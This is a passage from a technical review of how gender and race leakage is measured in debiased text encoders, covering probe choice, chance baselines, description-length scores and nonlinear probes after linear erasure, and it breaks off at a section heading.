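The AdS study reports a profession F1 of 99.9 for fine-tuned BERT, compared with 74.3 before fine-tuning. The 99.9 is hard to believe. The classifier would have to pick the listed occupation almost every time from a text that is supposed to omit it, even though the 28 occupations include both surgeon and physician and many people have more than one job.

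Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues offer no explanation for the 99.9. The FaRM paper has the same figure in the same place, but this is not independent confirmation, because Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi took their pre-trained and fine-tuned rows from the AdS study. Their only new measurement is for their own debiased encoder, which also scores 99.9. This makes a fluke of one training run unlikely, but the shared data could still be at fault.

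Testing on biographies already used for fine-tuning would explain the pattern well, because the fine-tuned and debiased encoders would score close to their training accuracy while the pre-trained encoder's score would not change. But a few duplicates would not be enough. Even if the encoder classified 95% of unseen biographies correctly, 98% of the test set would have to be biographies it had memorized to produce the reported score. The split itself would have to be wrong, and only for this dataset, because the same study reports ordinary task scores of 76.9 to 89.7 on the tweets.

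The other possible explanation is that the first sentence, which gives the job title, stayed in the text, so fine-tuned BERT only had to find the word "nurse" and copy it. A visible job title should also help a frozen encoder, yet the pre-trained score of 74.3 is lower than the 80.9% accuracy that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi got from frozen BERT in their own experiments. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the two numbers use different metrics and slightly different vectors.

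The published evidence does not show which explanation is right, or whether there is a third. Two easy checks on the data would help a lot: counting the test biographies that also appear in the training set, and searching each test biography for its subject's job title. After that, someone could fine-tune BERT on a new split with the first sentences removed and measure the score.

The answer matters for gender as well as profession, because the AdS comparison attributes 36.9 points of the drop in gender F1 to fine-tuning. Akbari and colleagues used FaRM's split for their fine-tuned BERT, and gender accuracy starts at 99.4% in their table of erasure times. If that figure is right, fine-tuning removed practically no gender information, and debiasing removed the rest. But the figure may be an error, because the heading of their table for frozen encoders also gives 99.4%, and one may have been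 copied from the other. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's results support a decrease after fine-tuning, but the 36.9 points should count as the result of one training setup until someone repeats it.

### What counts as the same probe

The most obvious way to run the same probe on every encoder is to use the same network, learning rate, penalty and number of training steps each time, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did. Anyone can reproduce this procedure, and it prevents researchers from tuning the probe harder on the baseline than on their own method. But settings that work well for one set of vectors may work badly for another, even when both hold the same information.

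Scale is the easiest case to work out. Suppose one encoder's vectors are exactly c times another's, so that h′ = ch. A linear probe with weights W on h makes the same predictions as one with weights W/c on h′. Many probes pay a penalty α‖W‖² for large weights, and on h′ this becomes

$$\alpha \left\lVert \frac{W}{c} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha \lVert W \rVert^2}{c^2}$$

With c = 0.1, the penalty for the same predictions is 100 times larger. A debiasing method that only shrank its vectors could therefore seem to have removed some of the attribute.

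Standardising the vectors fixes this. It also amplifies coordinates that barely vary, which is mostly desirable, since a method might otherwise leave z in a coordinate that varies too little for the probe to use. Scaling each text's vector to length one is a different operation, and riskier for a probe. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, scale vectors this way inside their erasure objective, so that the encoder can't lower its measured dependence on z just by shrinking them. The objective therefore ignores vector length, which could in principle still carry z. A probe that was also given only length-one vectors would miss that information.

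Vector dimension is harder to equalise. Simai and colleagues erase gender or race by compressing each vector to 512 numbers. The original vectors have between 768 and 4,096. The first layer of their probe has 128 units, so it has about 66,000 weights for an erased vector and 524,000 for an original DeepSeek vector. More weights allow a better fit but also more overfitting, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. A useful control would be to probe the original vectors after projecting them onto 512 random directions. Akbari and colleagues note that even random projections can keep most of the information a task needs, so if probe performance dropped sharply after erasure but not after random projection, that would suggest the erasure caused the drop.

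Sets of vectors with the same dimension can also differ in rank, the number of independent directions in which they vary. INLP's output still has 768 coordinates but may vary in only 468 directions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report that rank changed after debiasing, falling to 2 in one case. Learning rates chosen for ordinary BERT vectors may not work for vectors whose rank has changed.

A fairer definition of "the same probe" is the same model family and tuning budget. An evaluator might train probes for each encoder with the same ten combinations of learning rate and penalty, then test the probe that does best on the held-back part of the probe set. This comes closer to measuring what a user would want to know, which is how well someone could predict z from these vectors with reasonable effort. It takes more compute, and the choice of combinations may favour one encoder.

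An experiment by Akbari and colleagues is the best argument for accepting that drawback. They trained a network to erase gender in a single step, and their neural-network probes then scored at chance. A support vector machine, another kind of classifier, reached about 80% on the same vectors. When the researchers reduced the vectors' dimension and retrained the neural-network probes, those probes scored about as well as the support vector machine had. The original vectors still contained gender information, but the first probes had failed to learn it. If the researchers had used one fixed probe, they would have reported complete erasure.

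They now train ten probes for each set of vectors and report the highest test accuracy, which inflates the score slightly. On a balanced test set of 10,000 texts, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the best of ten independent guessers would average about 0.8 points above chance. Choosing the probe on held-out data, as in step 6, avoids this bias.

### Which layer and which position

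The probe should take the same vector that the later classifier will receive, which in most BERT studies comes from the last layer. Other layers are worth probing as a diagnostic. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that fine-tuning reduced gender information most in the final layers, so the last layer alone overstates the reduction across the whole encoder.

"BERT's CLS vector" can mean either the final-layer vector or the pooled version, which the standard implementation produces by passing the final-layer vector through one more trained layer. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the pooled version, while Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi use the final-layer vector for their frozen encoder. The "pre-trained BERT" baselines in different papers may therefore be based on different vectors.

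The main alternative to the CLS vector is mean pooling, which averages the final vectors of all the tokens. It is a fairer test of the pre-trained encoder, whose CLS vector summarizes the text poorly. It is harder to interpret for an encoder fine-tuned or debiased through CLS. The task classifier and the adversary received only the CLS vector, so the other tokens' vectors may keep gender information that the training did not target. A sensible compromise is to use CLS in all rows and add a mean-pooled row for the pre-trained encoder, which shows how much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from a better summary vector.

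GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek models have no CLS marker. Each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the first token's vector can't reflect the rest of the text. Akbari and colleagues therefore use mean pooling for these models, and Simai and colleagues follow them.

| Model | Vector for each text | Length |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Final CLS vector | 768 |
| GPT-2 | Mean over tokens | 768 |
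| Llama-3.2-1B | Mean over tokens | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Mean over tokens | 4,096 |

Another option is to use the last token, since it is the only one that can attend to the whole text. Simai and colleagues use it when they alter a model's vectors during text generation. For Llama-2-7B, they append a fixed cue to each biography and take the last token's vector just before the model turns it into a prediction. They avoid earlier layers because attention to the unaltered tokens in subsequent layers would partly undo the change.

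BERT and Llama differ in pooling and vector dimension in these studies, as well as in the model itself. Akbari and colleagues find that erasure reduces task accuracy less on Llama and DeepSeek than on BERT, and attribute this to representations that separate profession from gender more cleanly. Mean pooling alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-2 is also mean-pooled and its results closely match BERT's. But GPT-2 also has 768 dimensions, like BERT, so the larger vectors remain a possible explanation. Both studies keep these newer models frozen, so neither reports fine-tuned results for them.

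### Seeds and spread

Random seeds affect both encoder training and probe training. The probe's seed often matters little. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained three probes per encoder and found that the results were within 0.1% of their average. Retraining the debiased model can matter much more. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the variation between training runs was nearly as large as the adversary's effect on the hidden layer. If computing time allows only a few repetitions, it is better to use it to retrain the encoder.

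Recent papers repeat their runs but don't report the spread. Akbari and colleagues mention five runs in their main text and three in the appendix, where they say they report the run with the lowest trade-off curve. Simai and colleagues train every method with five seeds and report the seed with the best trade-off. Comparisons within each paper are fair, but comparing a curve from one paper with a curve from the other would mean comparing a worst run with a best one. Neither choice shows whether a gap of two or three points would persist with other seeds.

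## Scoring a probe: accuracy above chance and description length

Measured leakage depends on the chance level as well as the probe's score, so the choice of chance level can determine whether a debiased encoder appears to leak.

### The chance level for race on DIAL

On DIAL with sentiment as the task, a probe predicts race from the AdS scrubber's output with an F1 of 58.2. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe their datasets as balanced and compare this score with 50, which gives 8.2 points of leakage. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi later list the same model with a ΔF1 of 5.2. ΔF1 is the difference between the probe's F1 and the majority baseline, which is the score for always predicting the larger class.

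They don't report that baseline, but subtracting their ΔF1 from the F1 scores in the AdS study recovers it. This gives 74.3 − 10.9 = 63.4 for pre-trained BERT and 81.7 − 18.4 = 63.3 for fine-tuned BERT, both close to the 63.07% share of Standard American English that Akbari and colleagues report. The AdS score of 58.2 is below this baseline, so its ΔF1 of 5.2 must be an absolute difference. The other datasets follow the same pattern.

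| Dataset, z | Implied baseline | F1 after AdS | Signed difference | ΔF1 as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL (sentiment), race | 63.4 | 58.2 | −5.2 | 5.2 |
| PAN16, gender | 53.5 | 48.6 | −4.9 | 4.9 |
| PAN16, age | 51.6 | 50.5 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Biographies, gender | 54.0 | 57.1 | +3.1 | 3.1 |

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi don't mention taking absolute values, but doing so reproduces all four figures exactly, which suggests they did. In three of the four rows, the score is below the baseline, and the absolute value makes that difference count as leakage. FaRM's apparent advantage over AdS in those rows, with a ΔF1 of 0.2 on DIAL and 0.0 on PAN16, comes from this convention.

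With these signs, two AdS scores given earlier for PAN16 also need correcting. Adding ΔF1 to the baseline gave 58.4 for gender and 52.7 for age, but the AdS study reports 48.6 and 50.5. The drop from the fine-tuned encoder is therefore 20.0 points for gender, not 10.2, and 8.5 for age, not 6.3. The drops from the pre-trained encoder are 12.3 and 7.2 points. The AdS study has no score for race on DIAL with the mention task, but the printed ΔF1 of 21.7 is probably positive because the description length is close to that of pre-trained BERT.

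### What a score below chance means

Absolute distance from the baseline would be a sensible measure if an attacker could gain by reversing the probe's predictions. Reversal beats the constant guess only when the probe's accuracy is below 1 − m, where m is the larger class's share. On DIAL, that threshold is 36.6%. If 58.2 is the probe's accuracy on DIAL, reversing its predictions gives 41.8%, which is even further below the baseline. The two PAN16 scores are also too high for reversal to help.

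The usual reason for a score below the baseline is overfitting. A probe trained on nearly uninformative vectors can pick up accidental patterns in its training set and apply them to new texts, where they don't hold. In the extreme case, its guesses are random but match the class frequencies, and its expected accuracy on DIAL is

$$0.634^2 + 0.366^2 = 0.536$$

The AdS score of 58.2 is between this 53.6% and the 63.4% for always guessing the larger class. The vectors may therefore still contain some information about race, even though the probe is less accurate than always guessing the larger class. A score below the majority baseline proves neither complete removal nor leakage.

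F1 adds another difficulty because its baseline depends on how it is averaged over classes. A predictor that always answers "Standard American English" on DIAL has an F1 of 77.6 for that class and 0 for the other, so its macro F1, the plain average over classes, is 38.8. Micro F1 pools all the predictions and equals accuracy when each text has one label, so it is 63.4. The implied baseline in the FaRM table matches micro F1.

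The AdS scores may well use a different average. For Funpedia, a dialogue dataset with three gender classes, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report a precision of 33.3 and a recall of 27.0, which would be equal under micro-averaging. If the 58.2 on DIAL is a macro F1, it is 19.4 points above the constant predictor's score, and the vectors do leak race. The same 58.2 can therefore mean leakage of 8.2 points, no demonstrated leakage, or leakage of 19.4 points.

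The two metrics in the AdS study can give conflicting results. For age on PAN16, the F1 of 50.5 is below the baseline of 51.6, but the probe's score in a second table is 54.7, which is 4.7 points above 50.

A paper can avoid most of this by reporting the class shares of the test set and scoring a constant predictor with the same metric as the probe. It should report the probe's score minus the constant predictor's, even when the result is negative. Balanced accuracy, the average across classes of the share classified correctly, is also useful because a constant predictor always scores 50% on it when there are two classes.

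### Control tasks

A score well above chance can also mislead because it may reflect what the probe learned from its labels, rather than a pattern that the encoder made easy to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of it.

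They test for this with a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones that the probe can only memorise. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keep that tag wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

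Hewitt and Liang used vectors from ELMo, an encoder from the same period as BERT. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units tagged 97.3% of words correctly and matched 92.8% of the random tags, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly but matched only 71.2% of the random tags.

Comparing representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from it.

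Two later papers dispute the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that random tags can produce a rather trivial task, nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the encoder had random weights. Changing the encoder should have made little difference if the control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise. Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy.

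The original concern matters less for debiasing. If a probe predicts the gender of people whose biographies it has never seen, the vectors leak gender, whether or not the encoder made it easy to extract. The control task also doesn't transfer directly to biographies. Each text normally occurs only once, so memorising its random label can't help on the test set, and the control score will be at chance for any encoder.

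PAN16 would be a better dataset for one, because it has many tweets from each user. Researchers could give each of its 436 users a random gender label and split each user's tweets between training and test. If a probe predicted these labels about as well as the real ones on the same split, its accuracy on gender would mostly come from recognizing individual users.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's findings as their reason for reporting description length as well as F1.

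### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much a probe helps to compress the labels. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, an ideal code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 takes 3.32 bits. The total over all labels is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training, measured in bits.

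Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, and sending its weights would take extra bits. The online code avoids sending them. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed. Alice sends a first block of labels without using the vectors, and both then train the same probe on that block. She uses this probe to encode the second block, both retrain on the first two blocks, and they repeat this until Bob has every label.

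Divide n texts with K classes into blocks B₁ to B_S, and let p_j be the probability given by the probe that has trained on the first j blocks. The description length is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K - \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 p_{j-1}(z_m \mid h_m)$$

The first term is the code length of the first block's |B₁| labels. The sum includes only labels that the current probe wasn't trained on. Voita and Titov's first block contains 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the total number of labels sent, with the last three ending at 25%, 50% and 100%.

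A small example uses 800 texts with two equally common labels, and two encoders, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, each probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | No labels | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.6 | 73.7 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
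| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.8 | 64.4 | 0.6 | 147.4 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.9 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 60.8 |
| Total | | | 298.9 | | 408.2 |

By the last block, both probes predict equally well, so comparing their final accuracy would show no difference. But the probe on A's vectors needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy, and A's description length is 109 bits shorter than B's. A debiasing method that turned A's vectors into B's would have made the attribute harder to learn, but anyone with 400 labels could still learn it.

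To compare tasks with different numbers of labels or classes, Voita and Titov divide the length of a uniform code, which gives all K classes equal probability, by the measured length:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

The uniform code for the 800 labels takes 800 bits, so compression is 2.68 for A and 1.96 for B. If the vectors contain no information about a balanced attribute, compression should be about 1.

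Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo. On its lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was 96.3% accurate on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones. But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the description was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In the blog post *mdl probes*, Voita (2020) gives this stability as a reason to prefer description length to tuning a probe for selectivity, since a probe tuned on one control task may not suit other tasks.

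### Description lengths above the ceiling

A uniform code sends a two-valued label in exactly 1 bit. If the classes are unequal, a code that uses only their shares does slightly better, needing 0.95 bits per label for race on DIAL. This is the entropy of the labels, H(z). On average, no probe can bring the cost per label below H(z | h), the uncertainty that remains once the vector h is known, so

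$$H(z) - \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{n} \le H(z) - H(z \mid h) = I(z; h)$$

where I(z; h) is the information that the vector contains about the attribute. A short code therefore proves that the vectors leak at least a certain amount. A long code proves nothing comparable, because the probe may simply have failed to use what was there.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues divide their description lengths by the number of labels to get the bits per label for z below. The last five rows are dialogue datasets, where z is the gender of the person being talked about.

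| Dataset, z | Uniform code | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | AdS encoder | AdS scrubber output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| DIAL (sentiment), race | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.06 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| PAN16, gender | 1.00 | 1.87 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| PAN16, age | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.97 |
| OpenSub, gender | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| ConvAI2, gender | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.58 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
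| LIGHT, gender | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| Wizard, gender | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.47 | 1.84 | 1.95 |
| Funpedia, gender (3 classes) | 1.58 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 1.73 |

Every value for the scrubber output is above the uniform code. The excess can't indicate especially thorough debiasing, because no more information about z can be removed once the vectors contain none. Pre-trained BERT, which has not been debiased, also exceeds 1 bit in six of the eight two-class rows.

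A probe can exceed the ceiling by being overconfident. Suppose it is right half the time but always gives its answer a probability of 93%. Encoding a label takes 0.10 bits when the probe is right and 3.84 when it is wrong, so the average is 1.97 bits, the highest value in the table. Alice and Bob would need fewer bits with the uniform code. Probes trained on a few hundred labels and 768 coordinates, as in the first blocks, are especially prone to this. Any excess caused by overconfidence measures how poorly the probe's probabilities match its accuracy.

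But overconfidence doesn't easily explain why so many values approach 2. The FaRM study includes a subset of PAN16 with about 120,000 training tweets labelled for both age and gender. After FaRM, each label takes about 1.95 bits to encode for age or gender alone, and about 3.90 bits for the four combinations of the two. Both are about 1.95 times the length of the uniform code. It would be quite a coincidence if overconfidence inflated the two-class and four-class codes by the same factor.

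A counting error would produce this pattern. The block boundaries are cumulative, so the block that ends at 50% should contain only the labels between 25% and 50%. If a program encoded all the labels up to each boundary, the blocks would add up to about 200% of the data, and uninformative vectors would need about 2 bits per two-class label and 4 per four-class label. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and the studies' public code could confirm or refute it. Even if there was a counting error, overconfidence could also have contributed.

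The same PAN16 experiment contains another inconsistency. For AdS, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report 231.5 kilobits for age alone but 118.5 for the combination of age and gender. A code for the combination also encodes age, so the shortest code for the combination can't be shorter than the shortest code for age. They report 468.0 kilobits for the combination after FaRM, about four times the AdS figure, but this is poor evidence that FaRM protects these groups better.

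The lengths can still be used for some comparisons between encoders on the same dataset, as long as the same program produced them all. On DIAL, description length ranks the four representations in the same order as F1, with race easiest to extract after fine-tuning and hardest from the scrubber output. A large change well below the ceiling is also informative. For gender on Biographies, the value rises from 0.11 bits in pre-trained BERT to 1.74 after fine-tuning. Neither explanation for the inflated values could produce this increase on its own, although the reuse of training texts may exaggerate it.

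Small differences near the top of the range are much weaker evidence. On Biographies, AdS lowers gender F1 by 5.2 points compared with fine-tuning, but the description length barely changes, from 448.9 to 449.5 kilobits. The description length therefore gives almost no support to the claim that AdS removed more gender information than fine-tuning did.

The same measurement with shuffled labels would be a better reference point than the theoretical ceiling. The evaluator randomly reassigns the z labels among the texts, which keeps the class shares but breaks any connection with the vectors, and then runs the same program. If the shuffled labels take 1.95 bits each and the real ones 1.75, the vectors still help predict the attribute. If both take 1.95, the probe found nothing. The comparison reduces the effect of overconfidence and would expose a counting error, since a correct program with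 a well-calibrated probe should give about 1 bit per label for balanced shuffled labels.

### Whether description length is a better score

Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that description-length probes are not "inherently better" than ordinary ones for comparing encoders. Researchers had turned to description length partly because ordinary probes often failed to separate trained encoders from random ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra base their argument partly on their experiment with repeated test items, where even simple probes separated the two kinds of encoder on most datasets once the repeated items were excluded.

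The other part is theoretical. Statisticians developed minimum description length to choose between classes of models for one dataset. When researchers probe two encoders, they reverse this by applying one class of model to two sets of vectors. For a regular model with k parameters and n data points, the cost of describing the model is approximately

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n + C$$

where C becomes negligible for large n. The formula doesn't depend on the vectors, so the model cost is about the same for both encoders. Any difference in description length then comes from how well the probe fits, which ordinary probes already measure.

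This argument works well for a linear probe on a large dataset. With 768 coordinates and PAN16's 160,000 training tweets, describing the model takes about 6,650 bits, or 0.04 per label. The argument works less well for the neural-network probes in the debiasing studies. The default scikit-learn network has 100 hidden units and about 77,000 weights, so the formula gives roughly 666,000 bits for the model, four times the length of the uniform code for all the labels. The approximation clearly doesn't hold there, and the rate at which such a probe learns can differ between encoders, as in the example with A and B. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism of information-theoretic probing.

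Description length is still used to evaluate debiasing. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call it a reliable measure of erasure and report it for LEOPARD. This method projects vectors onto fewer dimensions and tries to make the distributions for the classes of z indistinguishable. They compare LEOPARD with FaRM and with KRaM, a later method that, like FaRM, builds on rate-distortion. For gender on Biographies, they measured description length on 100,000 training texts, so a uniform code would take 100 kilobits.

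| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Description length (kilobits) | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 99.4% | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 2.37 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 2.12 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 193.4 | 1.93 |
| LEOPARD with prior linear erasure, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 | 1.94 |

Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that FaRM and KRaM erase gender better than LEOPARD by this measure. But ranking by accuracy nearly reverses the order. The probe on FaRM's vectors is 4.7 points more accurate than the one on the 50-dimensional LEOPARD vectors, although FaRM has the longest code. All the debiased representations have codes much longer than the uniform code, and beyond that length a longer code is not evidence of better erasure. FaRM's 2.37 bits would still be longer than the uniform code if the program had counted every label twice, so its probe was probably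 overconfident.

Their results on word vectors support the same conclusion. With linear erasure applied first, reducing LEOPARD's output from 50 dimensions to 25 left accuracy at predicting binary gender at chance (50.4% before, 50.1% after). But the description length fell from 34.0 to 25.9 kilobits, which would usually mean that gender had become easier to extract. A more likely explanation is that the probe had fewer coordinates where it could find accidental patterns, so it made fewer confident mistakes.

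## How strong the probe must be

If a probe predicts z for texts it was never trained on, the vectors contain information about z. If it fails, another classifier might still succeed. Write A(f) for the accuracy of a classifier f and A* for that of the best possible classifier on the vectors h:

$$A(f) \le A^* = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k P(z = k \mid h)\Big]$$

Apart from sampling error, every probe's accuracy is a lower bound on A*. Nobody can compute A* for real vectors, because it depends on the unknown probabilities P(z | h).

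The chance level cancels when two encoders' scores are subtracted, but a probe's shortfall does not. With e for the shortfall A* − A, the measured drop from the pre-trained to the debiased encoder is

$$A_{\text{pre}} - A_{\text{deb}} = (A^*_{\text{pre}} - A^*_{\text{deb}}) + (e_{\text{deb}} - e_{\text{pre}})$$

On Biographies, a simple network predicts gender from pre-trained BERT vectors with 99.6% accuracy, so a stronger probe could raise accuracy by at most 0.4 points there, but it could raise it far more on the debiased vectors. A weak probe therefore makes the debiasing method look more effective than it is, even when every encoder gets the same probe.

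### Protection against linear probes

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a linear erasure method of the same name, defines protection relative to a family of classifiers. Vectors guard z against a family if none of its members predicts z better than a constant guess. For linear classifiers, the paper proves that this holds exactly when every class of z has the same average vector. One direction of the proof takes a single line. For any loss L that is convex in the prediction,

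$$\mathbb{E}[L(b + Wh, z)] \ge \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid z],\, z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[h],\, z)\big]$$

By Jensen's inequality, replacing each vector with the average of its class can't raise the expected loss. If the class averages are equal, the probe then makes the same guess for every text.

Equal averages leave plenty of room for other patterns. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and take four equally common values:

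| h₁ | h₂ | z | h₁ × h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Woman | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Woman | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Man | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Man | −1 |

This is the XOR pattern, in which z depends on whether the two coordinates agree. The average vector is (0, 0) for both women and men, so a linear probe trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can do no better than give everyone a probability of 50%. A network with two hidden units can compute

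$$\max(0, h_1 + h_2) + \max(0, -h_1 - h_2) = |h_1 + h_2|$$

which is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. The vectors are perfectly protected against linear probes and not protected at all against this one.

Even the linear guarantee is limited, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy isn't one. A straight line that cuts off the corner (1, 1) still classifies three of the four points correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of image vectors, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. They also note that a linear probe fitted to the data that LEACE was fitted on has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. That result doesn't show how well a probe would do on new texts, so even a linear probe needs a test set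 that the erasure method hasn't used.

Linear protection may be enough for a user who only plans to train a two-class linear classifier. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of such a classifier reveal nothing about the erased attribute. Some assumption is needed, because the line in the XOR example gives a positive answer for half the women and none of the men. The proof doesn't cover a classifier with 28 professions, and the paper warns that information may leak even when the later model is log-linear, like the softmax classifier used for professions.

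### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

XOR is an artificial example, but a nonlinear probe can also recover information from real vectors after linear erasure. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested this on GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers. They selected the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones, based on each word's position along a single "gender direction". They then erased gender with either INLP or FaRM and trained scikit-learn's neural network on the resulting vectors. They ran the same comparison on biographies and tweets.

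| Vectors, z | Chance | Before erasure | After INLP | After FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words, gender | 50% | 100.0% | 86.3% | 53.9% |
| FastText biographies, gender | 53.9% | 98.9% | 67.4% | 57.6% |
| BERT biographies, gender | 53.9% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 55.6% |
| DeepMoji tweets, race | 50% | 87.7% | 69.5% | 54.2% |

After INLP reduced the rank of the GloVe vectors from 300 to 210, the network still predicted gender with 86.3% accuracy. INLP leaves even more gender information in BERT's vectors. On the same biographies, gender accuracy after INLP is 27.5 points higher for BERT than for FastText, whose vectors are sums of fixed word vectors. A linear method that looks adequate on a simple encoder may therefore do very little on a more complex one.

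The GloVe experiment also included a weaker test, which INLP passed. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used a clustering algorithm to split the words into two groups without gender labels, then measured how well the groups matched gender on a scale from 0 to 100%. The match was 99.9% before erasure, 0.31% after INLP and 0.006% after FaRM. But a probe trained with labels still scored 86.3% on the INLP vectors, so a near-zero match is weak evidence of removal for FaRM too. The case for FaRM on GloVe therefore depends on its probe score of 53.9%.

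Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented FaRM and got 52.7% on GloVe, so the result is reproducible. But they also used scikit-learn's networks as probes, so their result doesn't show whether a stronger probe would do better.

### Ten probes instead of one

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi describe FaRM's probe scores of 53.9% on GloVe and 55.6% on BERT biographies as near-random. Both scores come from scikit-learn's default network, which has a single hidden layer.

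In their Obliviator paper of March 2026, Akbari and colleagues replaced it with ten probes and kept the highest accuracy. Three were networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained from different seeds. The other seven were support vector machines (SVMs) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which classify a vector by its similarity to training vectors:

$$k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert h - h' \rVert^2\right)$$

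A large γ makes similarity fall off quickly with distance, so the SVM can fit very fine patterns. A second setting, C, controls how heavily training penalises misclassified examples. Akbari and colleagues used γ values from 0.5 to 10 and C values from 1 to 10.

They then attacked INLP, AdS, FaRM and two kernel methods, kSAL and KRaM. The last two columns give the leakage left by whichever of these did best, in points of accuracy above chance. The second column gives the lowest leakage, in points of F1, that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had reported with the default network for BERT debiased during fine-tuning.

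| Task, z | Default network, fine-tuned | Ten probes, fine-tuned | Ten probes, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL mention, race | 0.3 (FaRM) | 12 | 12 |
| DIAL sentiment, race | 0.2 (FaRM) | 13 | 9 |
| Biographies, gender | 3.1 (AdS) | 14 | 8 |

With the chance levels that Akbari and colleagues use, the fine-tuned gaps correspond to accuracies of about 62%, 76% and 68%. These are the results for the best earlier method on each task, so the other earlier methods leaked at least as much. On DIAL, FaRM's leakage rises from almost nothing to at least 12 points.

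The stronger probes may not explain the whole increase. Akbari and colleagues ran the earlier methods themselves and report accuracy instead of F1, and their version of the DIAL sentiment data has different class proportions. They also had a new method to promote. Running the default network and the ten probes on the same vectors would show how much of the increase comes from the probe. Still, keeping the best of ten scores inflates the result by only about a point, and an accuracy 12 points above chance on unseen texts would be hard to reach if the vectors contained no information about z.

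The earlier claims of near-random leakage therefore hold only for one small network, as do some later ones. LEOPARD's 54.1% gender accuracy on Biographies, for example, is an average over five runs of scikit-learn networks. An average is the wrong summary for a lower bound on leakage, because one successful run is enough to show a leak. Linear probes also remain in use. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) selects its models by linear leakage and reports a neural-network probe as a separate check. The paper states that its gains hold at equal linear leakage and don't guarantee complete removal.

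### When neural probes fail on vectors that leak

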